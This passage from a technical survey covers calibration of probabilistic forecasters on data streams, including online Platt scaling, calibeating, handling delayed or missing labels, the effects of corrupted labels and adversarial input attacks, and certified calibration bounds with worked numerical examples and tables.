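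The method builds on an algorithm by Hu and colleagues (2026). A fine grid normally creates a lot of noise, but Liu and colleagues prove that on a nearly stationary sequence this algorithm seldom uses forecasts far from the typical probability. Only a few forecast values then accumulate noise, so the forecaster can use a finer grid. The forecaster starts again when a test detects a change in the sequence. Unlike the window methods for drifting data, this approach needs no justified limit on the rate of drift. However, its guarantee still concerns the ℓ1 error of the whole record, so it does not ensure that each forecast is close to the current probability.

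### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

If a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, a good calibration record is no evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to take an umbrella. A forecaster who predicts the running average would also end up near 50%.

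Algorithms with a guarantee against adversaries can behave in the same way on real data. Gupta ran Foster's method on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012, using ten possible forecasts from 0.05 to 0.95. After about 2,000 rounds, every forecast was 0.35. The overall frequency of rain was about 0.37, which lies in the interval for 0.35. Rule 1 allows the forecaster to repeat a forecast as long as the average outcome over the rounds with that forecast stays in its interval, and the method does not reward distinguishing wet hours from dry ones.

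The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters in the alternating example. It is the sum of a calibration term, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcome frequencies, and a refinement term, which is the average variance of the outcomes among rounds with the same forecast. Both forecasters have a calibration term of 0. The refinement term is 0 for the forecaster who alternates and 0.25 for the one who always says 50%. Sharper forecasts have a lower refinement term, but none of the calibration guarantees above limits the refinement term.

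The forecaster can improve sharpness by running a separate copy of Foster's method for each of several groups of rounds. If rainy and dry days alternate, using one copy for odd days and another for even days soon produces forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05. The forecasts are then calibrated within each group as well as overall, whatever the adversary does. However, they are noisier because each copy learns only from its own rounds. With k groups of equal size, the bound on the total error grows from 1.5·T^(2/3) to 1.5·k^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so eight groups double it. The forecaster still has to find groups that separate wet days from dry ones, and an obvious way is to group days by a trained model's scores.

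## Recalibrating an existing model on a live stream

A bank can keep its model's information by running a separate copy of Foster's method for each range of scores. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) add a step before this correction. They adjust the scores with a Platt curve that is updated after every outcome, then correct the adjusted scores bin by bin. In each round, the model scores a new case, the forecaster announces a probability, and the label arrives before the next case.

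### A Platt curve that keeps learning

Finding the intercept a and slope b of a Platt curve is a logistic regression with a single input, logit(z), where z is the model's score. A forecaster can therefore use any algorithm for online logistic regression. Such an algorithm nudges the curve after each label instead of refitting it to the whole record. The version that Gupta and Ramdas use, called the online Newton step, works as follows:

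1. Start with a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.
2. Forecast p with the current curve. When the label y arrives, compute the gradient g = (p − y)·(1, logit(z)), the direction in which a and b would have to move to make the forecast worse.
3. Add the 2 × 2 matrix g·gᵀ to a running sum A, which starts at 100 times the identity matrix.
4. Subtract 10·A⁻¹g from (a, b). If the result lies more than 100 from the origin, bring it back to that distance.

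Suppose the first score is 0.8 and the label is 0. The step changes a to −0.08 and b to 0.89, so the same score would now give 0.76. Later steps are usually smaller because A keeps growing.

The guarantee for online Platt scaling concerns log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual label. Regret is the method's total log loss minus that of the best single curve, chosen with hindsight among all pairs with a² + b² ≤ B². If all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the regret after T rounds is at most

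2(e^B + 10B)·ln T + 1

for every sequence of scores and labels. With B = 2 this is about 505 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round, and 0.0008 per round after a million. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 per round, so the bound is useful in long streams. It grows quickly if the model is so badly miscalibrated that only a large B will do. Another algorithm, AIOLI, has a bound of 22B·ln(BT), which at B = 5 and 10,000 rounds is about 1,200 instead of 3,700. Gupta and Ramdas still preferred the Newton step, because it was much faster and gave better calibration in their experiments.

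### Why low regret is not calibration

The best Platt curve can itself be miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The curve with the lowest log loss maps them to 0.12, 0.37 and 0.72, which gives an ℓ1 calibration error of 0.11. On i.i.d. data from this population, more labels only bring online Platt scaling closer to these wrong values.

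Matching the best fixed curve is also a weak standard when the data drift. Suppose half of the cases score 0.9 and half score 0.1. These scores match the outcome frequencies in the first half of the stream, but the two frequencies swap in the second half. The best single curve then forecasts 0.5 for every case, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 has no regret. That forecaster's loss is 0.69 per round, whereas using a separate curve for each half would reduce it to 0.33.

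In simulations, online Platt scaling did better than this bound guarantees. Gupta and Ramdas trained a logistic regression on the first 1,000 of 6,000 points. The true probability alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 along a line, and the inputs drifted along it into regions absent from the training data. For the first few hundred test points the model was still accurate, and online Platt scaling left its forecasts almost unchanged. Between rounds 3,500 and 4,000 the model's scores were nearly unrelated to the true probabilities, which no Platt curve can correct, and the method gave cautious forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4. By the last 500 rounds the model's forecasts were the opposite of the truth, and the method had learned a negative slope, which turned high scores into low forecasts. It also adapted when the share of positive labels fell from 95% to 5%, and when the label probabilities drifted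 towards 0.5, which is a conditional shift. Gupta and Ramdas suggest that algorithms designed to limit regret over recent rounds might do better still.

Because its forecasts involve no randomness, online Platt scaling also has no protection against an adversary.

### Tracking the average in each bin

Foster and Hart coined the word "calibeating" in 2023 for methods that beat an expert's forecasts by correcting their calibration. The forecaster uses the expert's forecast only to choose a bin, then announces a forecast based on the earlier outcomes in that bin.

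In the simplest version, the new forecast is the average label of the earlier cases whose Platt forecasts fell in the same bin. Suppose the Platt forecast is 0.32 and there are ten bins of width 0.1. If 50 earlier Platt forecasts fell between 0.3 and 0.4, and 23 of those cases had label 1, the new forecast is 0.46. If the bin is empty, the new forecast is the bin's midpoint. Gupta and Ramdas call this combination TOPS, for tracking plus online Platt scaling. It resembles histogram binning with a calibration set that grows by one case per round, except that the Platt curve used to assign cases to bins also keeps changing.

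Tracking removes most of the calibration term of the Brier score and leaves mainly the refinement term. Foster and Hart proved that the Brier score of the tracked forecasts exceeds the refinement term of the binned originals by at most (ln T + 1)/(εT), where ε is the width of the bins. For ten bins and 10,000 rounds this is 0.01. An expert whose forecasts are typically off by 0.2 has a calibration term of 0.04, so tracking would improve its Brier score by about 0.03. (It gives back a little if the expert's forecasts distinguish between cases within a bin, because tracking ignores those differences.)

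Tracking could also lose some of the distinctions that the Platt forecasts make. Gupta and Ramdas prove that it raises the refinement term by at most ε + ε²/4 + (ln T + 1)/(εT), which is 0.11 in the same example. This is a weak guarantee, since the refinement term cannot exceed 0.25, but in most of their experiments the measured loss was 0.005 or less.

TOPS has no calibration guarantee. Suppose the labels in one bin are 0 for 500 rounds and then 1 for another 500. The tracked forecast, an average of all past labels in the bin, stays at 0 for the first half and climbs slowly to 0.5 in the second, though every label in that half is 1. The ℓ1 calibration error over the 1,000 rounds is 0.35. Binning protects against this lag only if the Platt curve moves the affected cases to a different bin.

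### Hedging inside each bin

HOPS, for hedging plus online Platt scaling, runs a separate copy of Foster's method in each bin instead of taking an average. The copy for Platt forecasts between 0.3 and 0.4 can announce any midpoint from 0.05 to 0.95, so it can correct the Platt curve by as much as the outcomes require. On every sequence, the expected ℓ1 calibration error is at most

ε/2 + 2/(ε√T).

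The first term is the rounding error of Foster's grid. The second comes from the excesses and deficits. With m = 1/ε bins and m possible forecasts in each, there are m² combinations of bin and forecast, and each has its own excess or deficit. As with a single copy, the expected sum of their squares is at most T, so their expected sum is at most m√T, or 1/(ε√T) per round. Rounds from different bins that share a forecast can only offset each other's errors, so merging them does no harm. (Gupta and Ramdas use a more general theorem, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.)

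After 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The bound is smallest when ε = 2T^(−1/4), where it also equals 2T^(−1/4), or 0.2 after 10,000 rounds. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 2.56 million labelled rounds, which would take 70 years for a bank that makes 100 loans a day. Without the factor of 2 in the bound's second term, it would take 640,000 rounds.

| Method | Labels for a bound of 0.1 | Labels for 0.05 | Labels for 0.025 | What the bound covers |
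|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning, 10 bins, α = 0.1 | 2,600 | 10,600 | 42,400 | Every bin, for future cases, if all data are i.i.d. |
| Foster's method without scores | 3,400 | 27,000 | 216,000 | Average error of the record, any outcomes |
| HOPS | 160,000 | 2,560,000 | 41,000,000 | Average error of the record, any outcomes |

Histogram binning needs four times the data to halve its error, and HOPS needs sixteen times. The last two rows differ because HOPS keeps the model's information, which requires learning a separate correction for each bin. The HOPS bound on lost refinement, ε + (ln T + 1)/(ε²T), also takes many rounds to become useful. It is 0.20 after 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, and 0.05 after 2.56 million rounds with ε = 0.05.

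Before the idea had its name, Kuleshov and Ermon (2017) proposed in *Estimating Uncertainty Online Against an Adversary* to bin any expert's forecasts and hedge inside the bins. Gupta and Ramdas credit the main idea as much to them as to Foster and Hart, and say that the calibration bound for HOPS is identical to one in the 2017 paper. Gupta and Ramdas add a particular expert, online Platt scaling, and a tighter bound on how much hedging can worsen the Brier score.

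### Tests on drifting and shuffled data

Gupta and Ramdas compared the methods on four public data sets on bank marketing, credit card defaults, customer churn and fetal health. To create drift, they sorted the cases roughly by one input. In the marketing data, for example, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit, they sorted 12,000 customers by age plus a little noise. The base model was a random forest of 1,000 trees, trained on the first 1,000 cases (626 for fetal health). They ran each experiment 100 times, with ten bins and the same settings for every data set.

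The comparison included the raw forest, a Platt curve fitted once to the first 1,000 test cases, and a Platt curve refitted every 500 rounds to all labels so far (both numbers were smaller for the fetal health data). On the drifting data, online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than all three, and calibeating usually lowered it further. TOPS had the lowest error on all four data sets, by a clear margin. Shuffling the cases, to make the data nearly i.i.d., brought the other methods' errors closer together, but TOPS still had the lowest.

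The refitted curve did almost as well as online Platt scaling on these data sets. It did much worse only in simulations with ten inputs, where either the direction of greatest variation in the inputs rotated through 180 degrees or the share of positive labels rose from 50% to as much as 90%. TOPS again had the lowest error in these simulations.

Halving or doubling the bin width did not change the ranking of the methods, although HOPS improved slightly with narrower bins. Histogram binning that was refitted at intervals often beat online Platt scaling on shuffled data, but the results under drift were mixed. Adding tracking hardly changed histogram binning, which already predicts something like a running average. Beta scaling, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling, had lower errors than online Platt scaling in most cases.

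All of these drifts were gradual, and sorting by an input produces a covariate shift. The experiments are a good reason to try TOPS first on ordinary streams, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a sudden recession and none of how it would perform against an opponent. Gupta and Ramdas suggest HOPS for sensitive applications because it has a guarantee, but on a stream of 10,000 cases that guarantee is only the 0.25 or 0.2 calculated above.

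### The fewest rounds that can work

HOPS needs many rounds partly because its hedging ignores the size of the expert's forecast once it has chosen the bin. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, found a method with a better rate and proved that no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In each round the forecaster sees an existing forecast q, which can come from any model, and announces a forecast p. For a target ε, they require two things of the record:

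- The expected ℓ1 calibration error of the new forecasts is at most ε.
- Their expected Brier score is at most ε² higher than that of the existing forecasts.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Foster's method satisfies the first in a long enough game, and copying q satisfies the second. The ε² is on the natural scale for the Brier score, because if label 1 has probability q, a forecast that is off by ε raises the expected Brier score by exactly ε².

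The algorithm uses a fine grid of forecasts. For each grid forecast s it keeps a number u between −1 and 1, which is negative if s has been too low so far and positive if it has been too high. It also keeps two weights, α for calibration and β for the Brier score, which add up to 1 and shift towards whichever target the record is missing by more. In each round it does the following:

1. For each s, work out the cost under both possible labels y, which is α·u·(s − y) + β·[(s − y)² − (q − y)²].
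2. If some s has no positive cost under either label, announce it.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbours of which the lower has a positive cost only under label 1 and the upper only under label 0. Choose between them at random so that the expected costs under the two labels are nearly equal.
4. When the label arrives, update u, α and β.

Suppose q is 0.42, the two weights are equal, and past forecasts of 0.4 have been too low (u = −1) and those of 0.5 too high (u = 1). Forecasting 0.4 would give a penalty of 0.31 if the label is 1, and forecasting 0.5 would give a penalty of 0.29 if the label is 0. If the forecaster instead chooses 0.5 with probability 0.47 and 0.4 otherwise, the expected penalty is 0.026 under either label.

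Step 3 always finds a pair. For any s, the two costs cannot both be positive, because their average, with weight s on label 1 and 1 − s on label 0, is at most zero. In that average the calibration parts cancel, and the Brier part is at most zero because s is the best possible forecast when label 1 has probability s. At s = 0 the cost under label 0 is never positive, and at s = 1 the cost under label 1 is never positive, so the positive cost must switch from one label to the other somewhere in between. Foster's method finds its neighbouring excess and deficit in the same way.

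The number of rounds needed is of order ε^(−3). The best earlier results were ε^(−8), from Kuleshov and Ermon, and ε^(−4), from Okoroafor and colleagues. For ε = 0.05, these orders come to 8,000, 26 billion and 160,000 rounds, without constants. With constants included and the settings used in the proof by Hu and colleagues, the guarantee takes about 1.8 million rounds, which is in the same range as HOPS. The advantage over HOPS at this ε is a tighter bound on the rise in Brier score, 0.0025 compared with 0.10 for HOPS after 2.56 million rounds.

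The proof of the lower bound uses a stream in which the existing forecasts are already perfect. They cycle through a grid with spacing ε between 0.25 and 0.75, and each label is 1 with the forecast probability. Copying the forecasts adds nothing to the Brier score, but in each group of rounds with the same forecast, the average label still differs from that forecast by chance. Reducing this difference to ε takes about 1/ε² labels per forecast, and there are about 1/(2ε) forecasts, so the total is of order ε^(−3). A forecaster could reduce the noise by merging groups, but this would worsen the Brier score. With ε = 0.05, forecasting 0.5 in every round would raise the score by 0.025, ten times the allowed increase. Hu and his colleagues prove that no other way of merging helps by more than a constant factor. They disclose that language models suggested the argument.

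Recalibration is therefore strictly harder than calibration alone, for which Dagan and colleagues showed that slightly fewer than ε^(−3) rounds are enough.

A forecaster with several models can recalibrate against the best of them. For m models, this adds a number of rounds of order ln(m)/ε², which grows slowly with m. The method also works after tracking, which replaces each existing forecast with the average of the earlier labels that came with it. Recalibrating these averages gives calibrated forecasts whose Brier score is close to the refinement term of the original forecasts. TOPS also achieves this score but does not guarantee calibration. The result requires the original forecasts to take only about 1/ε distinct values. If every forecast were different, each would form a group of one, the refinement term would be zero, and no forecaster could match it. The theory covers the Brier score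 and similar losses but not log loss, which is unbounded.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier for cats and dogs. They replayed 2,000 test images 100 times in random order, and in the second half they flipped each label with probability 0.2. They also tested it on a classifier for 100 kinds of object, using a stream of a million images with no flipped labels. There they recalibrated only the probability of the top class.

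| Forecasts | ℓ1 error, cats and dogs | ℓ1 error, 100 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.154 | 0.233 | 65.5% |
| Tracking | 0.058 | 0.085 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 0.031 | 64.4% |
| Tracking, then recalibration | 0.013 | 0.066 | 63.5% |

Recalibration had the lowest calibration error in both tests. Tracking did worse on the cats and dogs, probably because its averages still contained the clean labels from the first half. But recalibration alone classified only 78.6% of these images correctly, compared with 82.4% when tracking came first. The unchanged network should score about 82%, since its accuracy is 90% on clean labels and 74% on the noisy ones. The label flips were also mild drift, since there was only one change and 100,000 rounds to recover from it.

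### Numerical outcomes and many classes

The methods described so far predict yes-or-no outcomes. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) covers any bounded outcome, such as tomorrow's wind power or one of k classes, and each forecast is a whole probability distribution. After each round, the forecaster records a list of errors. For example, if half of all outcomes should fall below the predicted median, one entry is 0.5 when the outcome falls below it and −0.5 when it does not.

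Let S be the running sum of these lists. In each round, the forecaster looks for a forecast whose error list has an inner product with S that is zero or negative, whichever outcome occurs. The squared length of S then grows by at most C per round, where C is the largest possible squared length of one error list. After T rounds, the average error list has a length of at most √(C/T), which is 0.01 for C = 1 and 10,000 rounds. Such a forecast always exists if the errors change continuously with the forecast and average zero when the outcome comes from the predicted distribution. Ordinary bins violate continuity, so a forecast near the edge of a bin must count partly towards the neighbouring bin.

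This guarantee holds without randomisation, even if the outcome depends on the forecast just announced. It therefore covers cases where drivers avoid a road after reading that a jam is likely, which Foster's method does not. However, because the guarantee relies on smoothing at the edges, someone who acts on a sharp threshold can still be wrong every time, as with the other smoothed measures.

However, finding the required forecast can be very hard. For k classes, the exact search is PPAD-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Marx and Kuleshov give exact algorithms for several kinds of calibration, but the running time typically grows exponentially, for example with the number of moments of the distribution that have to match. For other cases they propose ORCA, a gradient-based search that repeatedly computes the worst outcome for the current forecast and adjusts the forecast's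 parameters in response. ORCA can get stuck, so it does not guarantee calibration, but the forecaster can check before the outcome arrives whether the worst case would increase the error.

Marx and Kuleshov applied ORCA to four forecasting models on two series, hourly wind power in Texas and monthly sunspot numbers, for 1,000 time steps each. ORCA reduced the error in the predicted quantiles in all eight cases, by 13% to 92%. Isotonic recalibration, refitted to all past data at every time step, increased this error in five of the eight. ORCA's point forecasts were more than 10% worse than the original model's in two cases and better in two. Each forecast took 400 optimisation steps, which is practical for hourly wind power but perhaps not for a busy advertising server.

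Full calibration also needs too much data when there are many classes. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten, and each needs its own labels. The usual solution is to calibrate only the probability that the predicted class is correct. This is a yes-or-no event, so the binary guarantees apply, provided the forecaster keeps predicting the class that the original model ranked first. In the experiment with 100 classes, Hu and his colleagues rescaled the other probabilities after each correction and then selected the top class again. The top class could change, so their theory did not cover that experiment.

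### Late and missing labels

All of these guarantees assume that each label arrives before the next forecast. Late labels do little harm to histogram binning on i.i.d. data, because the forecaster only has to wait until enough have arrived. They do much more harm when outcomes are arbitrary, because the forecaster cannot correct errors it has not yet observed.

If labels arrive up to D rounds late, the forecaster can restore the guarantee by running D + 1 copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy has its last label before its next turn. But each copy learns only from its own rounds, and the best bound for HOPS becomes 2((D + 1)/T)^(1/4). With a delay of 99 rounds, a bound of 0.05 takes 256 million rounds instead of 2.56 million. For a bank that makes 100 loans a day and learns of defaults after a year, the bound is still above 1 after ten years, which makes it uninformative. In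 practice a bank would run one copy, store the bin and the forecast with each loan, and update them when the outcome is known. This may work well when defaults change slowly, but the proofs above do not cover it.

Some labels never arrive. If they go missing at random, the guarantee holds for the labelled rounds, which are a fair sample of the rest. If the outcome affects which labels go missing, the forecasts can look calibrated on the recorded labels and still be wrong. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and the bank records every default but only half of the repaid loans. The recorded default rate is then 33%, and any of these methods will move the forecasts towards it.

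The forecast can also determine whether a label arrives. Suppose a bank lends only when the forecast is below 0.2, and Foster's method is choosing at random between 0.15 and 0.25. The bank sees the outcome only when the method draws 0.15, so the deficit at 0.25 never shrinks while the excess at 0.15 can keep growing. The bank could lend to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and count each of their outcomes 20 times. The corrections are then right on average, but so noisy that the method may need about 20 times as many rounds, and the bank bears the losses on the extra loans.

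## Manipulated inputs and corrupted calibration labels

The adversary in the forecasting game chooses outcomes. Few real attackers can do that, but many can falsify the data the forecaster uses. A loan applicant can alter an application so that the model scores it as safer, and someone with access to the bank's records can change the outcomes recorded in the calibration set. Altered inputs change which cases fall into a bin after calibration, whereas false labels change the forecast.

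### False labels in the calibration set

Changing one label in a bin of N calibration points moves the bin's average label by 1/N, so changing k labels moves it by at most k/N. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the true labels, so their average lies within ε of the true frequency, and the average of the recorded labels lies within ε + k/N. With 10 bins of 1,000 points and α = 0.1, 50 false labels per bin raise the bound from 0.051 to 0.101. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the whole calibration set first, because the argument does not depend on which labels change.

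More data shrinks only ε, so if 5% of the labels in a bin are false, the bound stays above 0.05 however large the bin is. The limit on false labels also has to hold in each bin separately. An attacker who can change 100 of 10,000 labels can make all the changes in one bin of 1,000 and move its average by 0.1, while the ℓ1 error over all ten bins grows by only about 0.01. Forecasts of rare events are especially vulnerable. If 20 of a bin's 1,000 borrowers defaulted, changing those 20 labels lowers the forecast from 2% to zero.

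Random mistakes are easier to correct. If every label is wrong with the same known probability η, independently of everything else, a bin with true frequency q has an expected average of q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η. Solving for q gives

q = (observed average − η) / (1 − 2η).

With η = 0.1, an observed average of 0.26 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.2. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the accuracy in each bin for random errors among several classes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies a similar correction to the loss in Platt and temperature scaling, and estimates the error rates from several unreliable labels per case.

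The same formula can increase the error caused by a deliberate attack. Suppose a bin has 1,000 labels and a true frequency of 0.3, and an attacker changes 100 of its 300 positive labels to negative. The observed average falls to 0.2, and 10% of the labels are false. A bank that treats these as random errors will adjust the forecast from 0.2 to 0.125, further from the true frequency.

*LWCal* (2026) finds that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can be unreliable when calibration labels are corrupted, and proposes giving less weight to labels that the model's score contradicts. These weights depend on the same scores that need correcting. Suppose an overconfident model gives a score of 0.95 to 1,000 cases, of which 800 have a true label of 1. The other 200 are correctly labeled 0, but their labels contradict the score. Halving their weight would raise the average label from the correct 0.80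 to 0.89. The method has a more cautious version for data in which many labels contradict the scores.

### Cases moved between bins

Altered inputs leave the calibration set intact but break step 5 of the binning proof. Suppose a bin contains 1,000 new cases, and its forecast and true rate are both 0.8. If an attacker moves 100 negative cases into the bin, the true rate falls to 800/1,100 = 0.73. If the attacker also moves 100 positive cases out, it falls to 700/1,000 = 0.70. The forecast is then off by 0.1 for the whole bin and by 0.8 for the 100 cases moved in.

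Experiments on images show that such changes in score can be very large even when the predicted class stays the same. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made small changes to pixels that altered only the confidence, which is the score of the predicted class. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, two collections of object pictures, and on German traffic signs. The table gives the expected calibration error, and its last column is for an attack that lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones.

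| Data and model | Accuracy | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
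| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

Raising confidence has little effect on the average calibration error of an accurate model, and it reduced the error of some models that had been underconfident. It can still do harm, because the few wrong predictions then have confidence near 1. In theory, the combined attack can raise the calibration error to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For two classes and 90% accuracy, this limit is 0.55, since the confidence in the predicted class cannot fall below 0.5.

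Monitoring a model's accuracy cannot reveal these attacks, and detectors built for ordinary attacks often miss them. On CIFAR-100, when the attacker could only query the model, three detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 for an ordinary attack but 0.54 to 0.90 for the version that lowers confidence. On traffic signs, detection remained good when the attacker had full access to the model (AUROC of 0.87 to 0.99 for the combined attack).

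Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, report similar damage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack changed no pixel value by more than two steps on the usual 256-step scale and changed no predicted class, but it raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 3.7% to 47.2%.

Calibration attacks also affect models other than image classifiers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends them to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied language models that state their confidence in words. It found that attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error in most cases and had mixed effects on Llama-3-70B. Both models were badly calibrated before the attacks.

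### Recalibration as a defence

A map that uses only the score cannot be right for both clean and attacked inputs if they are correct at different rates at the same score. The same problem arises with two hospitals whose outcome frequencies differ at the same score. If an attacker lowers the confidence of many correct predictions to 0.5, predictions at 0.5 may be correct half of the time on clean images but 95% of the time on attacked ones, so any map is off by at least 0.225 on one of the two.

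Obadinma and his colleagues tried several defences for ResNet-50 against the combined attack. Compression scaling, which they proposed, raises low confidences, assuming that low confidence is seldom warranted in an accurate model. The output defence changes the model's outputs to mislead attackers who query it.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked | Caltech-101, attacked | Traffic signs, attacked |
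|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Spline recalibration | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| Output defence | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |

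Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave almost no protection against manipulated ones. Compression scaling protected much better, but it also hides real uncertainty about hard cases and does not help with wrong predictions made with high confidence.

A forecaster who knows the attack can include attacked cases in the calibration set. If these cases are of the same kind and as common as in future data, the data are i.i.d. again and the binning guarantee holds. However, an attacker has a strong incentive to switch to another attack. For prediction sets, *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives an approximate coverage bound in which perturbing the calibration data offsets part of the effect of perturbed test data.

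### Certified calibration

Tests of this kind cover only the attacks that someone has tried. A certificate is a limit that no attack up to a given size can exceed. Emde and his colleagues measure the size of a change by its length R, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where each value lies between 0 and 1. Their method, which they call certified calibration, has five steps:

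1. Smooth the model. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the model on many noisy copies of the image, and average the scores. This is randomised smoothing, and the averaged score z is the one that the forecaster uses from then on.
2. Bound how far each score can move. Noisy copies of an altered image come from the same bell curve shifted by R, and the two curves overlap so much that the new average must lie between Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
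3. Keep only the predictions whose class cannot change. If the model picks the top class for a share a of the noisy copies and the runner-up for a share b, no change shorter than (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)) alters the prediction.
4. Bound the Brier score. Give every correct prediction the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one the highest, then average the squared errors.
5. Search for the largest expected calibration error that the ranges allow, by choosing a bin for every prediction and a confidence that lies in both the bin and the prediction's range.

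With σ = 0.25 and R = 0.1, an attacker can move a confidence of 0.8 anywhere between 0.67 and 0.89. Suppose all predictions have a confidence of 0.8 and 80% are correct, so the calibration error is zero. The attacker can then raise the Brier score from 0.16 to at most 0.25. With bins of width 0.1, the attacker can raise the calibration error to 0.44 by putting the correct predictions in one bin and the wrong ones in another.

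If a single bin covered all confidences from 0.5 to 1, these changes would partly cancel and give an error of 0.085. Lowering every confidence to 0.67 would give a larger error, 0.13. The worst case for the Brier score is therefore not always the worst case for calibration error, so step 5 requires a search.

The limits in steps 2 and 3 are proven for the exact average over the noise. Emde and his colleagues estimated this average from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Allowing for chance in this estimate moves each end of the score's range by about 0.006 before step 2, and each certificate can still fail with probability 0.001. Given the ranges, the formula for the Brier score is exact.

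The search in step 5 is approximate. Its numerical method converged in all the reported experiments but is not guaranteed to find the maximum, so the result may be too low. The result may also be too high, because the ranges can allow combinations of scores that no real attack produces. A forecaster who needs a proven upper bound can use the square root of the certified Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, and its square root is at least as large as the average absolute gap, which is at least as large as the calibration error.

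The next table shows results for CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of object. The smoothed models had already gone through adversarial training. Each entry is the best value among models whose certified accuracy is close to the highest. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no change of that length can alter the prediction.

| Length of change R | Certified accuracy | Approximate worst calibration error | Certified Brier score | Proved limit on calibration error |
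|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.295 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.289 | 0.537 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.363 | 0.602 |

These limits cover only the test-set images whose predictions pass step 3, and they are useful only for very small changes. A change of length 0.05, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than a quarter of one step on the 256-step scale. The ImageNet attack that changes each value by up to two steps can have a length of about 3.04 on an image of 224 × 224 pixels, slightly more than the largest length that Emde and his colleagues certified. At a length of 3, their best ImageNet model had a certified accuracy of 22% and an approximate worst calibration error of 0.81.

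More noise narrows the ranges. With σ = 0.5 instead of 0.25, the confidence of 0.8 can only move between 0.74 and 0.85. But noise also makes the images harder to classify, so heavily smoothed models perform worse when the changes to an image are small and better when they are large.

Most of the computation goes into running the model on the noisy copies. At 100,000 copies per image, a test set of 10,000 images requires a billion runs, whereas the search takes under two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins on one graphics card. The reported errors are the largest of 16 searches. The smoothed model also needs many copies for every new case. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 increases the allowance for chance from 0.006 to 0.06.

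Histogram binning can use the ranges without the search. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 labelled test cases, 800 of them positive. By the ranges, 850 cases, including 680 positives, cannot leave the bin. The other 120 positives and 30 negatives can leave, and 50 positives and 50 negatives can enter from neighbouring bins. The positive rate is lowest, at 680/(850 + 80) = 0.73, if only the 120 positives leave and only the 50 negatives enter. It is highest, at 850/(850 + 170) = 0.83, if only the 30 negatives leave and only the 50 positives enter. A forecast of 0.8 is therefore off by at most 0.07 on these cases for any attack within the certified length.

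### Cheaper limits with weaker proofs

In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) add the observed calibration error in each bin, a Hoeffding margin, and R times the steepest slope of the confidence among the bin's images. This requires neither smoothing nor retraining. They tested the sum on 11 medical image datasets with R = 0.1, five kinds of perturbation and three sizes of vision transformer.

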